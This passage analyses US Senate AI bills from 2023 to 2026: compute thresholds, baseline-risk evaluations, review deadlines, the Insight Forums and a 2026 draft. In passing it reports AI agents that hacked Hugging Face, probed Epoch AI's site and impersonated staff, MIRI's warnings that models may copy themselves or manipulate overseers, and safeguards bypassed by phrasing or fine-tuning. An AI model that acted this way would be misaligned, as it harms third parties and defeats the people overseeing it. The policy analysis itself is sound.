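In the April letter, the senators had used a dirty bomb as an example, although it did not fit neatly into their four categories. Adding radiological weapons corrected this.

### Which models the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) defines a "covered frontier artificial intelligence model" as one that was trained using more than 10^26 operations, is accessible to users in the United States, and is either broadly capable and general-purpose or designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.

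The second condition sets no score or minimum standard for capability. It would exclude a huge system that only forecast the weather. Every leading chatbot would easily meet it, so for the companies the senators had in mind, the number of operations would determine whether a system was covered.

Read strictly, the third condition may exclude a model before release, because the model may have no users outside the company building it. Yet several of the bill's duties apply during training. A court would probably reject a reading that defeated the law's purpose, but covering models that a developer intends to offer in the United States would have avoided the question. The condition also extends the bill to foreign models, including a Chinese model that Americans can download, though an American court would have trouble punishing its publisher.

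The definition of a developer is broad, much like the later one in S.2938. It includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run or who fine-tunes a covered model (trains it further for a particular purpose). A ten-person firm that adapts a large open model to answer legal questions would therefore be a developer, with the same duties as the company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the original. The sponsors also wrote in the bill that new requirements should not keep out new entrants. To honour that, the office would have had to write much lighter standards for such firms, which the bill neither requires nor forbids.

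### The arithmetic of the threshold

The bill has a second number, which applies to buildings. The owner of a data centre must report its location and ownership if the machines there have a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second and a fast network connects them for training covered models. The two numbers fit together:

- 10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 1,000,000 seconds
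- 1,000,000 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day = about 11.6 days

No training run reaches the theoretical maximum speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent of that speed, the same data centre would need about 29 days to train a covered model. The reporting threshold therefore covers data centres that could train such a model in about a month.

An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI, performs about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a data centre would need about 100,000 of them to reach the bill's reporting threshold. The database *Compute-intensive models* assumes a cluster of that size in its estimate for Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The chips run roughly twice as fast in less precise 8-bit arithmetic, and the bill does not specify which precision counts, so an owner might have to report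 a data centre with only about 50,000.

Data centres have grown since the senators chose the figure of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that an Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. At full theoretical speed, the site could perform that many operations in about 40 hours.

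Outsiders have to estimate how much computing power was used to train most models. Epoch AI bases its estimates on the hardware and the length of the training run when it can, and otherwise on the model's test scores. It puts GPT-4 at about a fifth of the bill's threshold and some later models well above it.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Multiple of the threshold | Epoch AI's confidence |
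|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.21 | Low precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 0.34 | Low precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.64 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 | High precision |

Two of these models could be on the other side of the threshold. Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes the threshold. Estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which would be enough to put GPT-4.5 above it. An office enforcing the law could not rely on these estimates and would have to ask the companies, but the bill does not explicitly require developers to report how many operations they used.

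The sponsors deliberately excluded GPT-4 because they meant the bill for models that nobody had yet built. A more awkward problem was that later models could improve a great deal while staying well below the bill's compute threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, or less than about 6.3 × 10^25 operations. The bill would therefore not have covered most of them.

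GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding, and probably took less computing to train. New methods of post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text, had let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the initial training. Epoch AI adds that a model's abilities depend on tools such as web search, which a count of training operations leaves out.

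The bill also leaves unclear which operations count toward the threshold, since it refers only to the "total quantity of compute power" used in training. For example, a developer can use a large model to write training material for a smaller one. If training the small model took 2 × 10^25 operations and training the large one took 2 × 10^26, the small model is either far below the threshold or well above it, depending on whether the large model's operations count too.

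### Whether the threshold should fall or rise

On 17 May 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people, answered the senators' request for comments. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) recommended adjusting the threshold to account for better algorithms. MIRI cited research that the computing needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model from just above the bill's threshold two years later with an eighth of the computing, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations. MIRI therefore expected that the threshold would have to fall.

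The number of models expected to exceed the threshold is also an argument for raising it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its lower and higher scenarios for 2027 gave about 10 and 80. Epoch AI concluded that a regulator would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

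Both arguments are sound, but they conflict because they depend on different purposes for the law. The threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient if the law should cover every model above a fixed level of danger, but it has to rise as computing becomes cheaper if the law should cover only the few most advanced models of the day. The Romney group was concerned with a fixed danger, since a recipe for a pathogen is just as deadly when 200 models can supply it. MIRI's argument fits the group's purpose better, but a falling threshold would cover many more models, most of them harmless, and the office would need a quick way to clear those.

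MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the number quickly and eventually replace it with thresholds based on what models can do. The sponsors accepted only part of this. At least every two years, the commerce secretary would send Congress any recommended changes to the definition, based on the models' ability to pose the five risks. Congress would then have to pass a new law to make those changes. Three halvings could take place between recommendations, before Congress began work on a law.

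### The office and the checks on hardware

The commerce secretary would have 180 days to set up the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. Its head, a new under secretary, would need Senate confirmation and experience in national security. The staff would have to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, and the under secretary could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment and pay. These staffing rules partly addressed the concern Blumenthal raised in May 2023 about agencies without scientists. Besides its reviews, the office would study new and unforeseen risks and report on them to Congress every two years.

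The bill authorizes $50 million for the office, without specifying how many years the money should last. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations law, because an authorization only permits spending.

Within a year, the office would issue rules on how companies that sell advanced chips or rent out computing power must check their foreign customers. The companies would have to collect at least each customer's name, any internet address, its real owners and the place where it will use the product. They would also have to report customers or transactions that might threaten national security. The chips covered are those the government already lists for export control.

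The checks apply only to foreign persons, and the bill counts any company organised under American law as a US person, so a foreign buyer could set up a Delaware company and purchase through it. Buyers abroad can also lie about where the chips are going. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* analysed trade records and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI regards the difference as consistent with smuggling. A form asking where the customer will use the product would not have stopped this by itself, but it would have given investigators a record to check.

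### Standards during development

Developers would have to follow two sets of standards while building a model. One covers red-teaming and other techniques for reducing the five risks during training, including when choosing and processing training data. For example, a developer might have to remove from the training data detailed laboratory methods for making a virus more contagious.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write or select the other set of standards, which covers cybersecurity for model weights and other sensitive information. The bill sets no deadline for these standards, although most of the office's own rules are due within a year. Developers would report to the office on how they had applied both sets, but would not need its permission to train a model.

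### The test against a baseline

The main part of the bill is an evaluation that the office designs and the developer carries out. The sponsors called it a "take-home test". It checks whether a model can produce outputs that raise the five risks above a "baseline risk", which the bill defines as a person's ability to create such a threat without a covered frontier model.

Suppose that, without a new model, two out of 100 people with a computer and an internet connection can write a workable plan for growing a dangerous bacterium. If eight out of 100 can do it with the model, the model has increased the risk above this baseline, and the next question is whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. If still only two can do it, the model may contain a great deal of information about biology without having made anyone more dangerous.

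The definition does not specify who these people are, so the office would have to decide. A microbiology graduate and someone with no training start with different knowledge, and a model might help one much more than the other. The office could therefore choose a group that made almost any model look safe or dangerous.

The definition treats other AI models more carefully, excluding all covered models from the baseline. A developer therefore cannot argue that its product is harmless because a rival has released something nearly as dangerous. Without this rule, a series of small increases could each pass the test while the total danger grew. But the baseline still includes models below the threshold, so as these improve, a covered model will appear to add less. This makes sense for judging a single release, since forbidding it would achieve little if people could get the same help elsewhere.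 Including these models also means that a threshold set too high would both weaken the test and let more models escape it.

Once the office had defined the baseline and written a standard scoring guide, the developer would run the evaluation and submit the results. MIRI had warned against letting companies evaluate their own models and recommended compulsory outside audits. The bill partly addresses this concern. In a review, government officials would score the results themselves and could demand any further material they considered necessary, possibly including access to the model. But they would start from the company's own test, and the bill does not require an independent party to repeat it.

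### Review, prohibition and penalties

Before deploying a model, the developer must send the office a written notice with its findings. The under secretary may then choose to open a review. The office must complete any review within 90 days of accepting the notice and tell the developer the result within five more days. The under secretary may forbid deployment if the model poses national security risks of the five kinds that have not been sufficiently mitigated.

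The office would have to explain any prohibition. The developer could then submit new material and request a second review, which the office would have to complete ahead of other work, again within 90 days. The developer could also ask the commerce secretary to review the decision, which would take up to another 90 days. The bill does not mention appeals to a court, though general administrative law usually allows them. These rights are much clearer than anything in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework.

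Anyone who knowingly deployed a forbidden model could go to prison for up to 10 years. For any other breach, such as failing to run the evaluation, the office would impose a fine of up to $1 million a day. The prison term would probably worry executives more than the fine. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day. A company with costs on that scale could treat the maximum fine as a minor expense if an early release was valuable enough. The attorney general could also sue to enforce the law, and an injunction would be harder to ignore than a fine.

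### One model from training to release

Suppose an American company plans to train a general-purpose model using 3 × 10^26 operations, in a data centre with a theoretical maximum of 3 × 10^20 operations a second.

The owner of the data centre has already reported its location. The bill did not require the chip seller to check the company, because the company is American. Training takes about 29 days at 40 percent of full speed. During that time the company follows the red-teaming standards, protects the weights and reports to the office on both. It does not have to tell the office the day training starts.

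The company then runs the official evaluation. With the model's safeguards working, untrained volunteers do no better than the baseline. But the testers find a way of phrasing questions that gets past the safeguards, and volunteers who use it do noticeably better at planning the production of a toxin. The company decides that few people will discover this phrasing. It submits its findings and a notice on 1 March.

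The office accepts the notice on 8 March and opens a review. It must finish by 5 June and give its answer by 10 June. The reviewers conclude that other people will discover the trick too, and the under secretary forbids deployment. The company adds a separate program that checks the model's answers before users see them, repeats the tests, and on 1 July asks for a second review. The office has until 28 September to complete it and until 3 October to announce the result, seven months after the first notice.

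If the company then wanted to publish the weights, the new safeguard would be useless, because anyone running the model on their own computer could leave out the checking program. MIRI had also pointed out that further training can quickly and cheaply undo the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Under the April framework, the overseer could have licensed this model for use on the company's servers but refused to allow its open release. The bill has no tiers, but its definition of deployment includes releasing an open-source model. Publishing the weights would therefore arguably be a second deployment that needed a new evaluation and notice, though the bill could have said so explicitly.

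### Whether the company had to wait

The U.S. Senate bill would not have stopped this company from releasing its model on 1 March, as soon as it had sent the notice. The bill requires a developer to run the evaluation and notify the office, but not to wait for an answer. The prohibition on deployment and the prison term apply only to models that the under secretary has already forbidden.

The sponsors probably intended developers to wait. Hassan's office described a 90-day window for the review, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers would have to provide one. The bill lets the commerce secretary set timelines for developers' duties by regulation, and a rule requiring notice 90 days before release would have secured that window. But the bill doesn't require such a rule, so a secretary who disliked the law could legally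 leave the gap open.

The gap might not matter much for a model on the company's own servers. If the office forbade the model in June, the company would presumably have to cut off access, although three months of use might have done some harm by then. The gap is far more serious for published weights, because a prohibition issued after the 90-day review could not recover the copies already released.

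Hassan's office also claimed that the bill would ensure a "presumption of approval". Those words do not appear in S.5616, but its structure has much the same effect, because a model can go ahead unless the oversight office acts. This is the main difference from a licence. Under the April framework, a model would have stayed off the market until the overseer approved it. A company with a harmless product would much prefer the bill's approach, but if the office were short of money or scientists, that approach would also let dangerous products through without formal approval.

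S.2938, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, has the opposite weakness. It requires developers to join a testing programme before deployment but gives officials no power to refuse it. The two bills would work better together.

### Misuse and loss of control

The bill forbids the office to require evaluations for any risk outside the five it lists. The red-teaming standards have the same limit. MIRI's main objection to the April framework had been that this kind of list leaves out the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

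MIRI called the framework an excellent first step but argued that a capable system could cause a catastrophe even when its user meant well. It said developers do not understand the inner workings of their models well enough to predict what they will do in new situations. As a mild example, it cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users in 2023 although nobody at Microsoft had intended it to. MIRI warned that more capable systems might attack other computers to obtain resources, copy themselves elsewhere, or manipulate the people in charge of them. It asked the senators to require monitoring for such behaviour, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both already promised in their own safety policies.

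This would have changed both the content and the timing of the tests. A terrorist can't use a model without access to it, so testing before release is early enough. But a model that acts on its own could do harm during training or inside the company, so MIRI wanted evaluations from the training stage onwards. It also wanted cybersecurity standards to prevent models from escaping as well as from being stolen.

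In the U.S. Senate letter, the senators briefly defended their plan's narrow scope, presenting the plan as an addition to proposals on other risks, not a replacement for them. They also wanted to protect the American industry's lead and avoid shutting out new companies, and a shorter list of tests costs companies less to pass. They did not discuss loss of control or explain why they had left it out.

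A better argument for the limit is that the bill lets officials ban a product and send people to prison for releasing it, so companies need a standard they can understand in advance. Governments have decades of experience with pathogens, nerve agents and nuclear material, and the baseline gives them something to compare a model with. There was no equivalent for loss of control in 2024. MIRI itself acknowledged that evaluating a model's autonomy is much harder than evaluating its potential for misuse, because testers have to discover everything the model might do, not only what people can get out of it. It expected developers to need significant new research before they could show that they understood and controlled their models. If nobody could meet the standard, the office would have to ban every advanced model or pretend that some had passed.

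This is a good reason to limit the office's power to prohibit models, but not to limit the tests. The bill could have let the office require developers to test for autonomous behaviour and report the results, without letting it ban a model because of them. That would have given researchers evidence from the most advanced systems while the science was still at an early stage. Instead, the bill provides only for the study every two years, and the office could not use its compulsory evaluation to collect data for that study.

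Misuse and loss of control also overlap more than the dispute suggests. The bill's definition of red-teaming includes a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" related to the five risks, one of which is cyber, so the tests could cover a model that broke into computers without instructions. Even a test designed for misuse would show whether a model can hack, which an uncontrolled model would need to be able to do, though not necessarily whether it would hack unasked. Deception, manipulation of staff and resistance to being switched off would fall outside the tests unless they contributed to one of the five risks.

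Events in 2026 support MIRI's argument about timing. A July article in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* about the attack by OpenAI's agents was headlined "OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face". No terrorist or hostile government was involved. S.5616 has the same limitation as S.2938, because a review tied to deployment would have come too late for a model in internal use. The red-teaming standards would have applied earlier and might have helped, but the cybersecurity standards were meant to protect secrets, not contain agents.

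Epoch AI reported three smaller incidents on its own website in October 2026, during an outside evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. AI agents probed the site for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but they did not reach any private data. The probing would count as a cyber risk under S.5616. Impersonation is harder to classify, and an office restricted to five risks might not think to test for it.

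These incidents show that harmful behaviour without a malicious user was a practical problem within two years of the bill's introduction, and that it appeared during testing, the stage at which S.5616 was weakest. They are not evidence that a model can permanently escape human control, the outcome MIRI fears most.

### Ninety days in 2026

By 2026, the leading companies were replacing their models in less than 90 days, a review limit that may have seemed quick in 2024. On 16 September, Epoch AI ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on its index of capabilities and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second. By 17 November, 62 days later, Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which now led the index. If the office had accepted a notice for GPT-6 Astra on 16 September and used all 90 days, the review could have run until 14 December, four weeks after Epoch AI published its results for the successor.

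Each new version of a model would probably need its own evaluation and notice. The bill contains no exception for updates, and a company that trains an existing model a little further is still deploying one whose total training exceeds 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models by the start of 2027 counts only separate large training runs, not later versions of the same model. If the office spent its whole $50 million reviewing those 30, it would have less than $1.7 million for each.

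The bill would let the under secretary decide which models to review, and the pace of releases is a reason to allow this. The office could clear a minor update in a day and reserve its scientists for a model with a large jump in biological or cyber ability. To do this well, it would need the developer's test results for the old and new versions, which the bill would give it. Small changes could still add up, so the office would have to compare each new version with the last one it had examined closely, not just the previous one.

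If the commerce secretary had made developers wait the full 90 days, the delay would have hurt them. A company might have lost customers to a rival whose review finished a month earlier, and it might have responded by saving up improvements for fewer, larger releases, each harder to assess. But 90 days was the maximum, and the secretary could have set a shorter wait for updates than for new models. The first tests would also have come some time after the bill became law. Even if S.5616 had become law on the day the senators introduced it, the office would have had until 17 June 2025 to open and until 19 December 2025 to design its evaluation. xAI released Grok-3, the first model Epoch AI estimated to be above the threshold, in February 2025, before either deadline.

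## What the Senate leadership and the Commerce Committee did instead

When Romney's group sent its framework to the Senate AI working group in April 2024, Schumer had already been pursuing a different plan for almost ten months. It consisted of a speech, nine closed meetings and a report suggesting which subjects the committees should take up. Meanwhile, the Commerce Committee worked on its own bills. In July 2024 it approved two that would have given the Commerce Department more responsibilities on AI but would not have required companies to get permission before releasing a model.

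### The SAFE Innovation plan

Schumer gave the speech in June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. His SAFE Innovation framework had four aims: security, accountability, protecting the country's foundations (mainly democracy and elections), and explainability, which means that users can find out why an AI system gave one answer and not another. Innovation came before all four. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, from Senate Democrats, he calls it "our north star". He argued for guardrails partly because people who thought AI was unsafe would turn against it, which would slow the industry.

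Schumer acknowledged that AI could be extremely dangerous in the hands of foreign adversaries or criminal groups, and that people might be unable to manage the technology. But he proposed no agency, licence or compulsory test. Altman had suggested a licensing agency to Blumenthal's subcommittee five weeks earlier, and Schumer neither adopted the idea nor argued against it. He left open how far the government should intervene and how to balance private and open systems.

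Schumer was more definite about procedure. He thought hearings alone, in which each senator asks about a different issue for five minutes, would be too slow. He wanted to bring together experts with opposing views and do "years of work in a matter of months". The committees would still write the legislation, and he named Blumenthal, Hawley and Thune among the senators whose help he needed.

### The Insight Forums

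The first AI Insight Forum took place on 13 September 2023. The Reporter's *Sen. Young & colleagues hold first AI Insight Forum with tech leaders* describes an all-day event open to every senator. The guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Reporters and the public could not attend, and senators could question the executives only in writing. Hawley stayed away and called it a cocktail party for Big Tech.

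*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, from Senate Democrats, reports that Schumer came out "exhilarated" and praised the guests for speaking to each other "unvarnished". He also said that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. This was very easy to agree on, because someone who wanted a licensing agency and someone who wanted a research grant could both raise a hand.

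According to press accounts of the meeting, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the industry, said his team had cheaply stripped the safeguards from Meta's open model Llama 2 and got it to give instructions for a biological weapon. Zuckerberg answered that people could already find such information online. Neither claim settles whether the model made an attack easier, the comparison the Romney bill later required.

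Eight more forums followed, on subjects including jobs, elections, copyright and privacy. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted 127 guests at the first seven, 13 of them from labour unions. She considered the ninth, on national security, perhaps the least balanced. Its 21 guests included two civil society groups and one union, and most of the others came from technology and defence. Schumer referred to China, its government or its investors eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words.

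The eighth meeting, on the morning of 6 December, was devoted to catastrophic risk. The 17 guests included Bengio and Russell, who had testified in July, OpenAI's head of preparedness, a co-founder of Anthropic and the head of MIRI. Schumer began by asking each guest to take no more than 30 seconds to give a "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that artificial general intelligence would end in disaster, and a matching "p(hope)".

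Russell rejected the question, telling Miller that the outcome depended on what people decided to do, so it made no sense to forecast it like the weather. He also noticed that several guests put the probability at zero, and that nearly all of them had a financial interest in AI. He reasonably suspected that this interest influenced their answers, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had even more money at stake and had signed the statement on extinction risk that May.

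Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, preferred to compare the danger with other hypothetical ones, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Okezue Bell, who ran the non-profit Fidutam, thought that discrimination and disinformation could grow into much larger threats, so work on present harms would also help with future ones. The guests discussed whether warnings about AI were an attempt by companies like OpenAI to keep out competitors, but quickly rejected this theory, according to people who were there.

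The forum covered risks in its first hour and solutions in its second. Miller's list of topics includes regulatory bodies and risk thresholds, but some guests felt they had too little time for solutions. Two hours split among 17 guests allows at most about seven minutes each. One of the clearest known statements on licensing from the series came from IBM's Christina Montgomery. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* reports that she told a forum that AI was not an existential risk and that the country did not need a licensing regime. She had been less firm in May, when Graham got her to accept that some uses might need a licence.

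Apart from the four hosts, Miller lists only two senators at the eighth forum, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California. None of the seven senators behind the two oversight proposals is on the list, although Hassan attended part of the national security forum the same day. The forum closest in subject to their proposals therefore did little to connect their work with the leadership's.

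### Complaints about secrecy

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected to Schumer's approach from the start. In June 2023 they and the youth group Encode Justice wrote to him, supporting his aim of bipartisan legislation but opposing off-the-record meetings for senators. They asked him to publish the materials and open future meetings to the public. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) still regard the closed forums as a serious mistake, arguing that nobody outside the room could check the executives' claims and that, without public hearings, neither the press nor the public understood why Congress needed to act.

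The forums were closed, but Schumer's office published statements by the guests in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* and on similar pages for other forums. These were useful, but they could not show how guests responded to disagreement. The printed record of the May 2023 hearing includes Altman's answers to Graham and Kennedy, so anyone can hold him to them. The forums have no comparable official transcript.

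Hickok and Rotenberg also hold the closed meetings partly responsible for Congress's failure to pass AI laws. This claim is harder to accept, because Blumenthal and Hawley held public hearings on the same subject during the same months and did not get a law passed either. Open meetings would have produced a better record, but a majority leader also needs votes to pass a law.

### The roadmap of May 2024

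At the end of the last forum, Rounds said it was time for the committees to say what interested them. The Senate AI Working Group published its own conclusions, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024, 29 days after the Romney letter. The report draws on meetings with more than 150 experts and sets out areas of agreement that the four senators thought deserved bipartisan consideration. It lists suggestions in prose and contains no legal text.

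The roadmap's best-known figure is $32 billion, the minimum annual federal spending on AI outside defence that the senators wanted to reach as soon as possible. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* instead describes it as at least $32 billion over three years. The senators took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 had recommended doubling the money annually until it reached $32 billion in 2026. The roadmap did not bind the Appropriations Committee, which would have had to find the money.

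The four senators asked other committees to consider a national privacy law, gaps in liability, deceptive AI content in elections, and money for researchers who could not afford large computers. They asked whether existing liability standards needed to be clearer or stricter, but did not say whether the developer or the user should answer for harm.

Roll Call found that the roadmap and its accompanying material mentioned existential risk only once, in a passage about a forum where some guests were "quite concerned" about severe harm and others were more optimistic. The count is a little unfair, because the senators dealt with related subjects under other names. They asked committees to define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and base a policy on the answers. They also wanted an analytical framework for deciding when the law should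 require an evaluation before a model's release.

But these were all requests for further study. The Romney group had already proposed when to evaluate a model. The working group preferred rules based on what models can do and accepted other measures, such as computing power, only as temporary substitutes. In the meantime, it encouraged companies not to release systems that failed to meet industry standards. A company that ignored this advice would have faced no penalty, and the industry would have written the standards.

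Romney told Roll Call that the United States still had no rules restricting AI activity that could have existential or other serious consequences, and that he and his colleagues wanted some. But he thought legislation was unlikely that year because "we move as slow as molasses", particularly before an election.

Other people interviewed for the same article disagreed about how urgent the problem was. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had argued in a report that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the House who had signed the extinction statement, worried about chemical and biological weapons but said he and his colleagues were still gathering information. Chris Padilla, an IBM vice president, opposed licensing and wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for harm. He also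 argued that thousands of outside programmers examining an open model would find its dangers better than one company could.

In practice, the roadmap mainly returned the subject to the committees. That was a disappointing outcome for Romney's group, because committee chairs don't have to act on letters or bills. The Commerce Committee, however, already had two AI bills before it.

### S.3312: rules for particular uses

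John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar introduced the first of these, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, on 15 November 2023. It resembled the approach Montgomery had recommended in May, because most of its duties depended on what a system was for and none depended on how much computing was used to train it.

As introduced, S.3312 divided the systems it covered into two main groups. A "high-impact" system is one built to make decisions about a person's access to housing, jobs, credit, education, health care or insurance. A "critical-impact" system is one used in running critical infrastructure, in criminal justice, or in identifying people by their bodies or faces without their consent. Either use must also pose a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights.

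A company deploying a high-impact system would send the Commerce Department a yearly report on how it had designed the system and planned to keep it safe. The rules for critical-impact systems were stricter. A company offering software to control an electricity grid, for example, would have to assess the software's risks at least 30 days before making it available, repeat the assessment every two years, and send the results to the department. The department would write testing standards with help from an advisory committee, and companies would certify their own compliance.

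Large internet platforms would also have to tell users when they used generative AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would research ways to trace where digital content came from.

The bill would have done very little about the dangers Amodei described in July 2023. A chatbot that could explain how to grow a pathogen would have counted as a high-impact or critical-impact system only if somebody used it for one of the listed purposes. Its developer might have had to give information to a power company that adapted it, but the bill would not have required anyone to test it for biological risks. The bill's advantage was that it covered decisions already affecting people in 2023, when no public model was known to exceed the Romney group's threshold.

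Under S.3312, the commerce secretary could stop a company responsible for a critical-impact system from deploying such a system if the company deliberately broke the law. The ordinary penalty was a fine of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A company that honestly reported serious risks and certified that it had met the standards could still go ahead. Under the Romney bill, by contrast, officials could forbid a release because the model was too dangerous, even if its developer had followed every rule.

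### S.4178: a permanent testing institute

Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 18 April 2024, two days after the Romney letter. Todd Young, one of the four members of the working group, co-sponsored it.

S.4178 was meant mainly to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The Biden administration had set up the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology without legislation, so a later administration could close it or change its purpose without Congress. Under the bill, the institute's scientists would develop tests and voluntary standards for AI. The bill also provided for prize competitions, public datasets for training AI, cooperation on standards with allied countries, and facilities where government laboratories and companies could test models. Officials would look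 for existing rules that held AI back.

The bill would not have required developers to submit their models for testing. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute examine new models before release, but either company could have refused, and the institute could not have delayed a release whatever it found. The bill's supporters could fairly answer that someone had to learn how to test models before Congress required the tests. The institute's work could have supplied the reliable measurement that Amodei had called for in July 2023.

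### The markup of July 2024 and what followed

The Commerce Committee approved both bills on 31 July 2024, along with several other AI bills. Neither oversight proposal got that far. The committee also accepted an amendment to S.4178 from Ted Cruz, then its senior Republican. The amendment would have prohibited federal agencies from promoting the idea that AI should be designed to prevent unequal effects on protected groups, such as racial minorities. This gave Democrats a reason to oppose the bill, even though its main sponsor was the committee's Democratic chair.

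Neither bill reached a vote in the full Senate, and the annual defence bill, which often includes smaller measures, passed in December without them. Both lapsed on 3 January 2025. Hickok and Rotenberg note that Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations on AI, though some of the stalled bills had sponsors from both parties.

A third bill approved that day, Cruz and Klobuchar's Take It Down Act, had more success. It required websites to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in December 2024, and it became law in May 2025 after the sponsors reintroduced it in the next Congress. It dealt with a harm that already had identifiable victims, and senators did not have to agree on how dangerous future models might be.

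No law protected the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and redirected its work. It remained in the Commerce Department.

### The revived bill of 2026

By 2026 Thune was majority leader, Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, and both were working with Klobuchar on a new AI safety bill. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* calls it a revision of S.3312, the bill that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023. Mollenkamp and Behrmann (2026), in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, cite aides who said it built on that bill. Reuters described a proposal with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. These accounts concern the same negotiation, but the new text differed from S.3312. The senators had more than one draft and published none,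 so it is impossible to tell how much of the old wording survived.

The reported contents were much stronger. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". If the senators left that to the courts, companies might not know what the law required until a judge had ruled in a case against another developer.

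The negotiators also hoped to let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. They had not settled how much power officials would have, including whether the government would need a court order first or could block a model immediately and leave the company to sue. If a court order had to come first, the draft could leave the same gap for published weights as the Romney bill. If officials could act immediately, a mistake could keep a harmless product off the market for months.

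| | S.3312, as introduced in 2023 | S.4178, 2024 | Draft under negotiation, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI for listed high-risk uses; generative AI on large platforms | Models that developers choose to submit | The most advanced models |
| Main duty on companies | Assess risks, report, certify compliance | None | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic risks |
| Who tests | The company | The government, with the company's agreement | The government could send auditors |
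| Power to stop a release | Only after a deliberate breach of the law | None | Planned for models judged unsafe |

The draft still did not amount to licensing, because Reuters did not report that it required approval for every model. The government would apparently have to act against a particular release. The draft resembled the Romney bill more than S.3312 in this respect, and Cruz's description of its subject, catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", overlaps with the Romney group's list. Two of the senators who had backed S.3312's approach in 2023 were now discussing an idea the committee had not taken up in 2024. The intervening cyberattacks by AI agents and the warnings from AI executives are a more obvious explanation for this than the influence of a lapsed bill.

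The third main element was preemption, meaning that federal law would override state rules on certain AI risks, such as the use of a model to design nuclear or biological weapons. Companies would face one set of requirements, as Altman had asked for in 2025. Supporters of strict rules risked losing stronger state protections to a weak federal law. Cantwell, by then the committee's senior Democrat, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. She was not part of the talks in mid-September, but she had given the negotiators her views.

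### From momentum to standstill

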